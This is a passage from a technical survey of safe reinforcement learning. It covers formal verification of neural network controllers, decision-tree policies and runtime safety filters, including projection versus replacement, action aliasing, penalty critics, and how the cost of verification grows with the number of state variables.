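A safety filter checks every action while the system runs. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the trained policy is safe from every permitted starting state, and run it without a filter. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained policies and proved them safe in this way. Their longest proof covers 80 time steps for a car with three state variables. For a drone with twelve state variables, the proof covers 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds. The proofs cover so few steps because the verifier has to track a whole region of states through the policy network repeatedly, and its errors build up.

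### Pushing bounds through a network

A policy network consists of layers of neurons, each of which sums its inputs using learned weights and usually applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. To check the network for a range of inputs, a verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the first layer, uses them to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. If the output bounds exclude every unsafe action, the policy is safe for the whole range.

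Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, −x),  y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is |x|. (The paper describes it as always equal to the input, which is true only if x is not negative.) Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the action y is safe up to 1.5. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the computed bounds on y are 0 and 2, and the check fails even though y never exceeds 1. The bounds are too loose because they are computed as if the two neurons were independent, but only one can be positive at a time.

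Branch-and-bound splits the input range and repeats the calculation on each part. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same holds for x between 0 and 1 with the neurons swapped. Both halves pass, so the whole range is safe. If a part fails, the verifier splits it again. It stops when every part passes, when it finds an input that really is unsafe, or when it runs out of time or memory.

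Better verifiers need fewer splits because they track how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 never lies below max(0, z). This gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, and these bounds sum to 1, which proves the example safe without a split. Wu and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines such linear bounds with branching. But a straight line only approximates a bent function, and the approximation errors accumulate in a deep network. Larger problems therefore still need splits, and the number of parts can again grow exponentially with the state dimension.

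### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

A verifier can split on neurons instead of inputs. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed this choice for every neuron, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can check whether the property holds. With n neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of choices.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. This worst-case result does not determine how long any particular network takes to verify. It also concerns network size rather than state dimension, so a large network that balances a pendulum may be harder to verify than a small one that flies a drone.

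Their tests show that typical instances can be much easier than the worst case. They verified 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. But the program often had to split on only about 10% of the neurons, because the tighter bounds then fixed all the others.

The difficulty also varied with the property. On 42 of the networks, it took an average of 11 minutes to prove that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took an average of 2.7 hours on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

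### How over-approximation builds up in a closed loop

These proofs cover a single decision. To prove that a system stays safe over time, the verifier has to compute the set of states the action can lead to, feed that set back into the policy, and repeat this for every step. If the computed set is too large, the next step starts from a set that includes states the system can never reach.

Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The policy commands a = −5x, and each step changes x to x + 0.1a. The new distance is therefore 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step. A verifier that bounds the policy and the car separately does not detect this. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a lies between −5 and 5, and the next x appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps the verifier's bound on the deviation is about 58, although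 the true maximum is about 0.001.

Linear bounds avoid this error by preserving the relation between a and x. If the model of the system is also a neural network, the verifier can join the policy and the model into one network and compute bounds for the whole network. But a proof over k steps needs k copies of both, so the joint network gets deeper as k grows, and its bounds become looser again.

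### Training a controller together with its proof

Wu and colleagues build such a joint network and train the policy to be easier to verify. They replace the system's equations with a small ReLU network, which has two layers of 16 neurons for the twelve-variable drone. The proof includes no disturbance and no margin for the difference between this network and a real drone.

VSRL starts from a policy trained with an ordinary safe learning algorithm and divides the starting region into boxes. It then extends the horizon one step at a time. In phase k, the verifier computes bounds on where the system could be k steps after starting in each box. If the bounded set overlaps an unsafe region, training adds a penalty for the overlap. For a forbidden interval from 2 to 3 and a computed range from 1 to 2.2, the penalty is (2.2 − 2) · (3 − 1) = 0.4. Because the bounds are differentiable, the training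 algorithm can compute which policy changes would reduce the penalty. The policy can steer further from the unsafe region or behave in a way that gives tighter bounds.

Training a policy to be safe at step 30 may make it unsafe at step 10. VSRL therefore stores the boxes from earlier phases that came close to an unsafe region and keeps training on them.

Calculating the penalty for a long horizon takes a lot of memory, so VSRL reuses earlier results. For example, it can use the set computed after ten steps as the starting set for the next ten, so the joint network only has to cover those ten steps. This discards the relation to the original starting state but saves time. For the lane-following car, 20 rounds of training with a 20-step horizon took 25 seconds instead of 186.

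A single policy may still fail from some of the boxes. VSRL groups those boxes by the safety rule the system might break when it starts there, such as avoiding a particular obstacle, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the policy for each group. It repeats this until every box has a verified controller. At deployment, the starting state determines which controller runs. On the twelve-variable drone, a single controller was verifiably safe from 74.7% of the boxes, and several controllers together covered all of them.

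The table compares VSRL with five safe learning methods that produce no proofs of their own. The verified horizon is the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from the entire starting region.

| Task | State dimension | Verified horizon, VSRL | Controllers | Verified horizon, best other method | Reward, VSRL | Reward, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 1 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
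| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 2 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 4 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 2 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in full flight, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | not reported | 4 | 122 | 145 |

VSRL's proofs cover many more time steps than those for the other methods, and it lost a lot of reward only in lane following. Part of the gain comes from its policies being easier to verify, not just safer. On the planar quadrotor with fixed obstacles, for example, one of the other methods was safe for 50 steps from 99.3% of sampled starting states, but the verifier could not prove 50-step safety for any box of starting states.

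The proofs still cover only a small part of each task. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a 50-step proof covers one second of a ten-second episode. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly weaker than a proof of invariance, which has no time limit. They also tested each task from 10 million sampled starting states and found no violation in 500 steps, which is evidence of safety but doesn't prove it for the states they didn't sample.

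### What current tools can prove

Most verification tools for learned policies still analyse one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues' table of tools lists only three that cover several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. For single decisions, tools that propagate bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action is even harder. On a vertical collision avoidance system, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

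Marzari and colleagues also note that multi-step verification of learned policies has no standard benchmarks. The nearest equivalent is an annual competition for closed-loop systems with neural network controllers, but its organisers describe only two of the twelve benchmarks as using controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) gives the latest results, all measured on the same server. The table shows how long three of the four tools took to complete a proof. A dash means the tool found no proof or reported no result.

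| Benchmark | State dimension | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | – | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – |
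| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are not directly comparable.

The quadrotor result shows that a proof over five seconds is possible with twelve state variables. But this quadrotor only had to reach a given altitude and stay there, while the drone in Wu and colleagues' test had to avoid five obstacles. Six of the quadrotor's twelve variables also started at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the region a hundredfold along each of the other six variables.

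Spacecraft docking has only four variables and linear dynamics, but it remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety rule. The rule sets a speed limit that rises linearly with the distance to the other spacecraft, but speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the rule is nonlinear in the state variables. A cart-pole benchmark, also with four variables, requires 500 control steps. CORA solved it in 227 seconds, but only for a starting region reduced to 40% of its size along each axis. The other tools have not produced a proof for it. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets more conservative.

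CORA verified the robust navigation controller about 180 times faster than the other one. The two controllers have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training, and the robust one learned from sets of states instead of individual states. This supports Wu and colleagues' approach of training a policy to be easier to verify instead of waiting for a faster verifier.

Gains in verifier speed have slowed recently. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found speed-ups of up to tenfold over the previous year. Between 2025 and 2026, the set of solved benchmarks hardly changed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the other tools took about as long as before. All the benchmark controllers are small, with fewer than a thousand neurons.

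### Decision trees and counterexamples

Replacing the policy network with a decision tree removes one source of over-approximation. The tree compares individual state variables with fixed thresholds and assigns one action to each resulting region. A verifier can cut a box of states exactly along these thresholds, so only the model of the system still needs approximation. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) combines such a verifier with retraining. When a proof fails, VESPA traces the unsafe box back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there.

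In MountainCarContinuous, a car with two state variables has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. Only its starting position varied, and VESPA divided the range of positions into 16,384 pieces. A policy passed if VESPA proved that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the original policies passed. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs produced a policy that passed, compared with 46 when retraining left out the traced states.

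Balancing a pole on a cart, a task with four variables, was much harder. VESPA raised the average verified horizon from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, well beyond the ten steps proved in earlier work on decision trees. However, no run reached the required 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

In a single step, the computed box was typically at most 0.02% wider than the smallest box around the true set. But if a box extends even slightly across one of the tree's thresholds, the verifier has to cut off that piece and follow it separately with a different action. These pieces can cross further thresholds and split again, so they add work and spurious states.

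König and colleagues also show why a high score cannot replace a proof. One tree had a near-perfect average score but dropped the pole or left the track from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. If a policy fails this rarely, a test with 10 million samples, the number Wu and colleagues used, has about a 30% chance of finding no failures.

### One proof or a check at every step

A verified policy needs no extra computation at run time, apart from one lookup at the start if there are several controllers. The filters in earlier sections took from under a millisecond to more than ten seconds per action, and a filter that misses its deadline needs a fallback.

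A failed proof does not supply a safe action, so the engineer has to retrain the policy and verify it again, with no assurance that the next version will pass. VSRL and VESPA automate this loop. A filter can correct an unsafe proposed action immediately. It also protects the system during training, whereas a proof about a policy no longer applies once training changes the weights.

VSRL's proofs also assume particular obstacles, either fixed or moving along known paths, so a new arrangement requires a new proof. A filter that simulates a backup policy can instead check obstacles as the agent encounters them.

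Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that verifying a neural controller directly scales poorly because the network is complex and the over-approximation error grows with the state dimension. They instead verify a set of linear controllers before deployment, together with a schedule for switching between them. At run time, a shield computes which states the neural policy's action could lead to in one step. If any of these states lies outside both the verified reachable set and the starting region, the shield executes the linear controller's action instead.

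With a linear controller and linear dynamics, computing the reachable set mainly takes matrix multiplications, and Xiong and Jagannathan verified systems with more than 800 state variables. If a later reachable set fits inside an earlier one, the proof can extend beyond a fixed horizon, because the system stays within sets the verifier has already checked. For a nonlinear system, the noise bounds would also have to cover the linearisation error. The neural policy needs no proof of its own, but the shield must stay in place and check every action.

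## What projection does to learning

When a filter corrects an action, the policy learns from the reward and next state produced by the executed action rather than the one it proposed. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents with all three classes of filter. All the agents stayed safe, but those trained with projection usually earned less reward than those whose filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones.

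### Projection compared with replacement and masking

Krasowski and colleagues tested the filters on a pendulum and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane under random, bounded disturbances. Each system had to reach an equilibrium and stay there. All the filters used the same robust control-invariant set and so accepted the same actions, which means any difference in the results comes from how they corrected the others. They combined the filters with five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, and two versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for a finite list of actions. They trained each combination ten times, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

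The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor than on the pendulum. The table gives the average reward of the trained quadrotor policies for four of the algorithms, with the intervention rate in parentheses. Rewards closer to zero are better. The "penalty" columns are for agents that lost some reward whenever the filter corrected them.

| Algorithm | Projection | Projection, penalty | Random replacement | Random replacement, penalty |
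|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |

Without the penalty, projection changed 43% of the actions on average over these four algorithms, while random replacement changed about 10%. Random replacement also earned more reward with every algorithm except continuous PPO. The standard deviations are as large as 0.16, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

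Masking scored −0.16 with TD3, better than either of the other methods, but −0.43 with continuous PPO, worse than both.

Even projection was far better than no filter for most of these algorithms. Unfiltered TD3, SAC and continuous PPO scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94–96%. The safe set surrounds the quadrotor's hover target, so a filter that keeps the quadrotor in the set also keeps it near the target. Only discrete PPO learned the task without a filter, scoring −0.11 with no violations after training.

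Projection has a high intervention rate partly because, as with the car, an action on the boundary leaves few safe choices for the next step. A random safe action usually lies further inside the safe set. Sampling random safe actions also lets the agent explore the whole set, while projection makes it try the boundary disproportionately often.

The randomness seems to matter. Krasowski and colleagues also tested a filter that replaced unsafe actions with those of a fixed failsafe controller. Without a penalty, it earned almost the same average reward over the four algorithms as projection did (−0.27 versus −0.28).

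### What the algorithm records after a correction

Suppose the policy for the car in front of the wall proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the filter executes −0.43 m/s² instead. The learning algorithm can store the outcome under either the proposed action or the executed one. It can also store the outcome under the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or store it twice, once under the proposed action with the penalty and once under the executed action without it.

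Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one can ruin training with PPO, because PPO assumes that the stored actions come from the current policy, and corrected actions do not. With discrete PPO and random replacement, switching from proposed to executed actions lowered the average reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the intervention rate from 2% to 82%. The switch made little difference for TD3 and SAC with random replacement, because these algorithms can learn from actions no matter how they were chosen.

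Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both projection and replacement. A constant penalty was enough to achieve this, but the effect varied by algorithm. With projection, the penalty cut discrete PPO's intervention rate from 46% to 2% but left TD3's at 26%. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, or may fail altogether if the agent finds a way to score well without doing what the designer intended.

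They advise against projection because, in these tests, it intervened more often than replacement, was more complicated to implement, and sometimes failed when small numerical errors left the solver without a solution. But they say it may be the most suitable choice for engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

The advice rests on two stabilisation tasks, which probably favour random replacement. When the goal is to stay in the middle of the safe set, a random safe action does little harm. It could do more harm in a task that requires a precise path close to an obstacle, where the nearest safe action preserves most of the policy's original action.

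### Different proposals with the same outcome

Markgraf and colleagues analyse one reason projection can interfere with learning, which they call action aliasing. Suppose that in some state all actions above 1 are unsafe. The filter then executes 1 whether the policy proposes 1.5 or 4. Both proposals lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the data that 1.5 is closer to being safe than 4.

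When actions have several components, the filter maps all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the constraint boundary to the same action. In the earlier barrier-function example, the constraint was ã₁ + 2ã₂ ≥ 3, and the filter changed the proposal (1, 0) to (1.4, 0.8). It would also change (0, −2) to (1.4, 0.8), because both proposals lie on the same perpendicular line. Proposals that differ along the boundary still lead to different actions. At a corner, where two boundaries meet, the filter maps a wedge of proposals to a single point.

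How this affects training depends on how the algorithm improves the policy. TD3 uses a second network, the critic, which estimates the return q(x, u) that follows from taking action u in state x. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights θ in the direction

(change in the action per change in θ) × (slope of q with respect to the action).

If q rises as the action gets smaller, the policy learns to propose smaller actions. The filter can enter this calculation in two places.

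When the filter is treated as a layer of the policy, the policy's output is the corrected action, and the critic evaluates only safe actions. To update the weights, the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection. In a single-step task with reward −(executed action − 0.5)², the best action is 0.5. If the policy proposes 1.5, the filter executes 1. The critic correctly gives a slope of −1 at that action, meaning that a smaller action would earn more. But the executed action stays at 1 whether the proposal is 1.5 or 1.4, so the derivative of the projection is zero. The chain rule multiplies the two slopes, giving −1 × 0 = 0, and the policy does not change.

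In the two-component example, the derivative of the projection is the matrix

[ 0.8  −0.4 ]
[ −0.4  0.2 ]

Multiplying the matrix by the perpendicular direction (1, 2) gives (0, 0), so any learning signal in that direction disappears, while the signal along the boundary remains. At a corner formed by two constraints, the whole matrix is zero.

If the filter is treated as part of the environment, it is one more unknown feature of the system for the learning algorithm, and the critic evaluates the proposed action. In the one-step task, every proposal above 1 earns −0.25. An exact critic therefore has zero slope above 1, and the policy again stays where it is.

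Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements, but learning can differ between them. The zero derivative is a property of the projection, so it affects every update made through a corrected action. The critic is exactly flat only if it is exact. A real critic is a smooth approximation fitted to limited samples, and it may slope up or down towards the unsafe region. This slope can move the policy, though not necessarily in the right direction.

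For some algorithms, the position of the filter makes no difference. A2C samples its actions from a distribution and uses a critic that evaluates only states. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this makes its updates identical in both arrangements. Aliasing can still slow its learning, because all proposals that lead to the same safe action look equally good.

Projection did worse than replacement in the tests of Krasowski and colleagues. Random replacement likely did better because it explores the interior of the safe action set, where the critic can learn the value of better actions. Aliasing does not explain the result. A failsafe controller answers every unsafe proposal in a given state with the same action, which hides more information than projection does, and random replacement gives every unsafe proposal the same expected outcome.

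### Three ways to restore the learning signal

If the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

In the one-step task with w = 1, proposing 1.5 now gives a reward of −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5, while proposing 4 gives −0.25 − 9 = −9.25. The critic's output is no longer flat across these proposals, so the policy can learn to propose smaller actions.

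A penalty in the reward cannot fix the zero derivative of a filter inside the policy, because the learning signal still has to pass through the projection. Other researchers have therefore added the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss, which bypasses the projection. This distance loss moves the proposal towards the safe set, but by smaller amounts as the proposal gets closer. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the excess over 1. A proposal of 1.5 falls to about 1.05 after ten updates, but this loss alone never moves it below 1.

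The distance loss also does not account for later corrections. If the car in front of the wall brakes at −0.43 m/s², only full braking is safe in the next second. If it brakes at −0.8 m/s² instead, any acceleration from −2 to about −1.43 m/s² is safe in the next second. Both actions are safe now and have zero distance loss, but braking at −0.43 m/s² makes another correction much more likely.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, an additional network that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties for a proposed action. The policy update combines the ordinary critic's gradient, which passes through the projection, with the penalty critic's gradient, which bypasses it. Because the penalty critic's estimate includes penalties for later corrections, it can favour actions in the interior of the safe set.

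### Results on four tasks

They tested these remedies on a pendulum, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a robot that must reach a goal among three obstacles, and the household energy system described earlier. The table gives the average return of the policies trained with TD3. Values closer to zero are better, but returns are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with reward penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with distance loss | Same, with penalty critic |
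|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly lower returns on every task except the pendulum, and several training runs did not converge. This agrees with the analysis, since the derivative is exactly zero, whereas the critic is only approximately flat. Both the distance loss and the penalty critic improved the result on all four tasks. In the statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty.

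The columns with a remedy show the best of four values of w, chosen after the fact, so they overstate how well the remedies work. The reward penalty is very sensitive to w. On the quadrotor, w = 2 cut the average number of corrections per episode from 194 to 46 and improved the return. On the pendulum, where the filter already hardly ever intervened, the same value lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the household task, w = 1 eliminated the corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. A low intervention rate is therefore not evidence of a good policy, because the agent may simply be staying far from the boundary.

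The best remedy depends on where the best safe action lies. On the pendulum and the quadrotor, it is usually in the interior of the safe action set, which suits the penalty critic. The navigation robot has to pass close to obstacles to take the shortest route, so its best safe action is often on the boundary. The simpler distance loss did better on that task.

On the pendulum, A2C's average return was −177 without a remedy, and the filter corrected about 170 actions per episode. With the distance loss, the return rose to −7.1 and the corrections fell to about 12. On the navigation task, however, A2C did best without any remedy. A reward penalty with w = 2 lowered its return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised corrections from 57 to 100 per episode.

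Training also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long with the filter in the policy as with the filter in the environment, because the algorithm has to calculate how the solution of each projection problem changes with the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues recommend the filter in the environment as a strong starting point, particularly when a suitable penalty is hard to find. They recommend the improved versions with the filter in the policy when the higher return justifies the extra computation.

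### Learning through a differentiable simulator

A critic estimates from samples how the return depends on the action. If the simulator is differentiable, the algorithm can compute this dependence directly by applying the chain rule to the simulated dynamics. The resulting gradients are usually less noisy, so the policy can often learn from fewer simulated steps. Walter and colleagues developed the first safeguards for this type of training.

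The filter again appears as a factor in the chain rule:

effect of the proposal on the reward = (direct effect of the executed action + effect through the next state) × (change in the executed action per change in the proposal)

With ordinary projection, the last factor is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Walter and colleagues therefore want a filter that preserves every direction in its derivative, changes smoothly, and intervenes as little as possible.

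Keeping different proposals distinguishable conflicts with leaving safe proposals unchanged. Besides projection, Walter and colleagues studied ray masking, which in its original form shrinks all proposals towards the centre of the safe action set. If actions range from −4 to 4 and those from −1 to 1 are safe, ray masking divides every proposal by 4. The proposals 1.5 and 4 become 0.375 and 1, so they remain distinguishable and the derivative is never zero. But ray masking also changes 0.8, which was already safe, to 0.2. Walter and colleagues adapted the safeguards' gradient calculation and one of the mappings to make them more suitable for training that uses these derivatives.

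In tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, the approach matched or exceeded both unfiltered training and algorithms that estimate gradients from samples, in sample efficiency and final performance. A projected agent can thus learn efficiently if the training method handles the projection properly. However, the approach requires a differentiable simulator, and its gradients can be misleading for systems with abrupt changes, such as a robot whose feet strike the ground.

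### When a filter does not lower the best achievable return

Aliasing affects how easily an agent finds a good policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a good policy remains available if the filter is permissive enough.

The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which counts an action as safe whenever it is certain to keep the system in the largest control-invariant set. Such a filter has two properties:

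- Whatever the policy proposes, the filter executes a safe action.
- If the proposal is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

It does not matter how the filter chooses a substitute for an unsafe proposal, so projection and replacement both qualify if they use the complete set of safe actions. The theorem further assumes that every episode starts in the invariant set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It then makes three claims:

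1. The system stays in the invariant set throughout training, whatever the algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, if its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold.
3. If a policy's return behind the filter is within ε of the best possible there, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

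The third claim follows from comparing two ways of choosing an action. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s, and let V(s′) be the value of the next state. For a perfect filter,

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · expected V(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) ].

On the left side of the equation, the agent may propose any action and the filter corrects it, while on the right the agent chooses directly from the safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter never executes an unsafe action and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Since the discount factor γ is below 1, the equation determines V uniquely, so the best achievable value is the same in both cases.

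This is compatible with the problems caused by aliasing. In the one-step task, the best policy behind the filter proposes 0.5 and earns the maximum reward of 0, as the theorem guarantees. But a slope-following algorithm that starts at 1.5, where the slope is exactly zero, never reaches 0.5. The theorem does not cover how quickly an algorithm learns, and it guarantees convergence with the filter only where convergence was already guaranteed without it.

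The experiments used a simulated wheeled robot from Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. The robot received 72 sensor readings in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task. Both filters relied on a learned fallback policy. One used a learned value function to decide whether an action was safe. The other worked like model predictive shielding, simulating up to 100 steps of the fallback policy with a standstill as the terminal set.

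The simulation-based filter had no violations in any of the five training runs on either task. The value-based filter had some because of errors in its network, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO. With either filter, SAC's final return was at least as high as without one. On the Circle task, SAC learned faster and reached a clearly higher return with the simulation-based filter, probably because fast driving near the wall otherwise ends many episodes early. CPO learned much more slowly but eventually matched the others on the Goal task.

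These results are encouraging but do not test the theorem directly. Neither filter was perfect, and both replaced unsafe actions instead of projecting them. The comparison was also made against other trained agents rather than the best possible safe return, which nobody knows for these tasks.

The theorem does not cover a conservative filter, because such a filter rejects some safe actions, so the two sides of the equation may differ. For example, the largest invariant set allows the car in front of the wall an acceleration of up to −0.43 m/s², while the planning filter allowed at most −0.5. If the reward increases with speed, the best policy behind the planning filter is slightly slower, however long the agent trains. The loss is larger for a drone whose filter uses a convex approximation that excludes the shorter way around a pillar. If the filter accepts a fixed, smaller set of actions,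 the same proof shows that the agent can still achieve the best return possible within that set. The proof does not limit how far this return falls below that of the best safe policy.

The theorem assumes a fixed filter, so it does not cover filters that change during training, such as those of SPICE and VELM. It also does not cover a predictive filter that falls back on its previous plan, because that filter's output depends on the stored plan as well as on the current state and proposed action.

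A perfect filter is also impractical to compute for most large systems, because the grid needed to find the largest invariant set becomes too big. The paper's experiments therefore use neural approximations. An engineer who wants a proof of safety for such a system usually has to accept a smaller safe set and possibly a lower return.

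## Why the cost grows with the complexity of the task

Methods for proving actions safe differ in when they do their computation and in how fast it grows with the complexity of the task. In the table, n is the number of state variables.

| Method | Computed beforehand | Computed per action | Growth with n | Growth with horizon | Growth with obstacles | Largest system shown | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
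| Hamilton-Jacobi, grid | Value at every grid point | Table lookup | Exponential | More solver steps | None if fixed; moving ones add variables | 4 variables, or 10 if the system splits into parts | Hard, apart from grid error |
| Hamilton-Jacobi, neural network | Trained network | Network evaluation | Depends on the shape of the value function | Longer training | Value function harder to fit | 40 variables | Statistical |
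| Control barrier function | Formula for the safe set | Small quadratic program | Polynomial for sum-of-squares at a fixed degree | None | One inequality each, which may conflict | Line of five cars | Hard if formula and model are valid |
| Predictive filter | Terminal set, margins | Planning problem | Cubic | Cubic | More constraints, non-convex | 12 variables | Probabilistic |
| Reachable sets | Sets for regions of states | Mixed-integer program | n⁵ per set; exponential if regions must be split | More sets to check | Exponential in the worst case | 10 variables in a planning model, 6 in a vehicle model | Hard up to the horizon |
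| Linearised learned model | Fitted model | A few quadratic programs | Polynomial | Error bound can grow exponentially | One program per convex piece | Small benchmark tasks | Probabilistic, if a safe plan always exists |
| Learned backup policy | Backup policy, small terminal set | Simulation and quadratic program | n³ per simulated step | Proportional simulation time, more inequalities | One inequality per simulated point | 10 variables | Hard for an exact model |
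| Verified policy, no filter | Proof for all starting states | Almost nothing | Exponential in the worst case | Bounds loosen | New proof for each arrangement | 12 variables, for 0.3 to 5 s | Hard up to the horizon |

None of the hard guarantees in the table applies to a system with more than 12 state variables, and the proofs for 12 variables cover at most five seconds. This limit has several separate causes, and fixing one often makes another worse.

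### Covering a space and following a set

The amount of computation grows fastest when a method treats regions of the state space one by one. A grid is the simplest example, but the same growth occurs when an engineer precomputes reachable sets for small starting regions, or when a verifier splits the starting states into boxes. Cutting each axis into two pieces gives 64 regions in six dimensions, 4,096 in twelve and about 10¹⁸ in sixty. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more dimensions with two pieces per axis, and only two more with 31 pieces.

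Following a single set through time avoids this, because the number of values that describe the set grows only polynomially. But polynomial growth can still be too fast. The n⁵ reachability algorithm needs 32 times as much work for 12 variables as for 6, and 100,000 times as much for 60, which is roughly the number of variables for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. If the six-variable computation took one millisecond, the sixty-variable one would take 100 seconds. An n³ method, such as simulating a backup policy together with its sensitivities, would take 1,000 times as long for 60 variables as for 6.

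### Obstacles, coarse sets and deadlines

Obstacles add computation regardless of the number of state variables. A rectangular obstacle that matters in 20 time intervals gives the mixed-integer solver about a trillion combinations to consider, and each further obstacle of this kind multiplies that number by about a trillion.

A robot's own body also creates constraints. A humanoid with 31 links has 465 pairs of links that could in principle collide. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) cites the number of constraints that can be active at once as a main reason safety filtering is harder for humanoids than for simpler robots. Even when each constraint is easy to satisfy alone, there may be no action that satisfies all of them.

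Engineers can save time by using simpler sets, but the loss of accuracy gets worse with dimension. Suppose the uncertainty about the state is a ball of radius r in n dimensions, and the filter encloses it in a box. The corners of the box are r√n from the centre. For a safety rule that depends equally on all the variables, the filter then applies 1.4 times the necessary margin in two dimensions, 3.5 times in twelve and 7.7 times in sixty. Eventually the margin uses up all the free space, and the filter can no longer prove any action safe, even though safe actions exist.

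The filter must also finish its computation within one control step, which is at most 20 milliseconds for a quadruped that receives new joint commands 50 times a second. If the filter reserves computing time, its prediction has to start from a larger set of states, which makes the check more conservative. A larger system therefore takes longer to check, and more uncertainty builds up during the computation. Yun and colleagues point out that looking further ahead, which gives the backup policy more time to reach safety, never shrinks the safe set but adds constraints to every projection.

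One way to meet the deadline is to train a network to output the corrected action directly. *FAITH* reports that on two small tasks, choosing among 1,025 sampled actions took 18 times as long as running such a network. The network is fast because it skips the search, which also means that nothing checks whether its output is safe.
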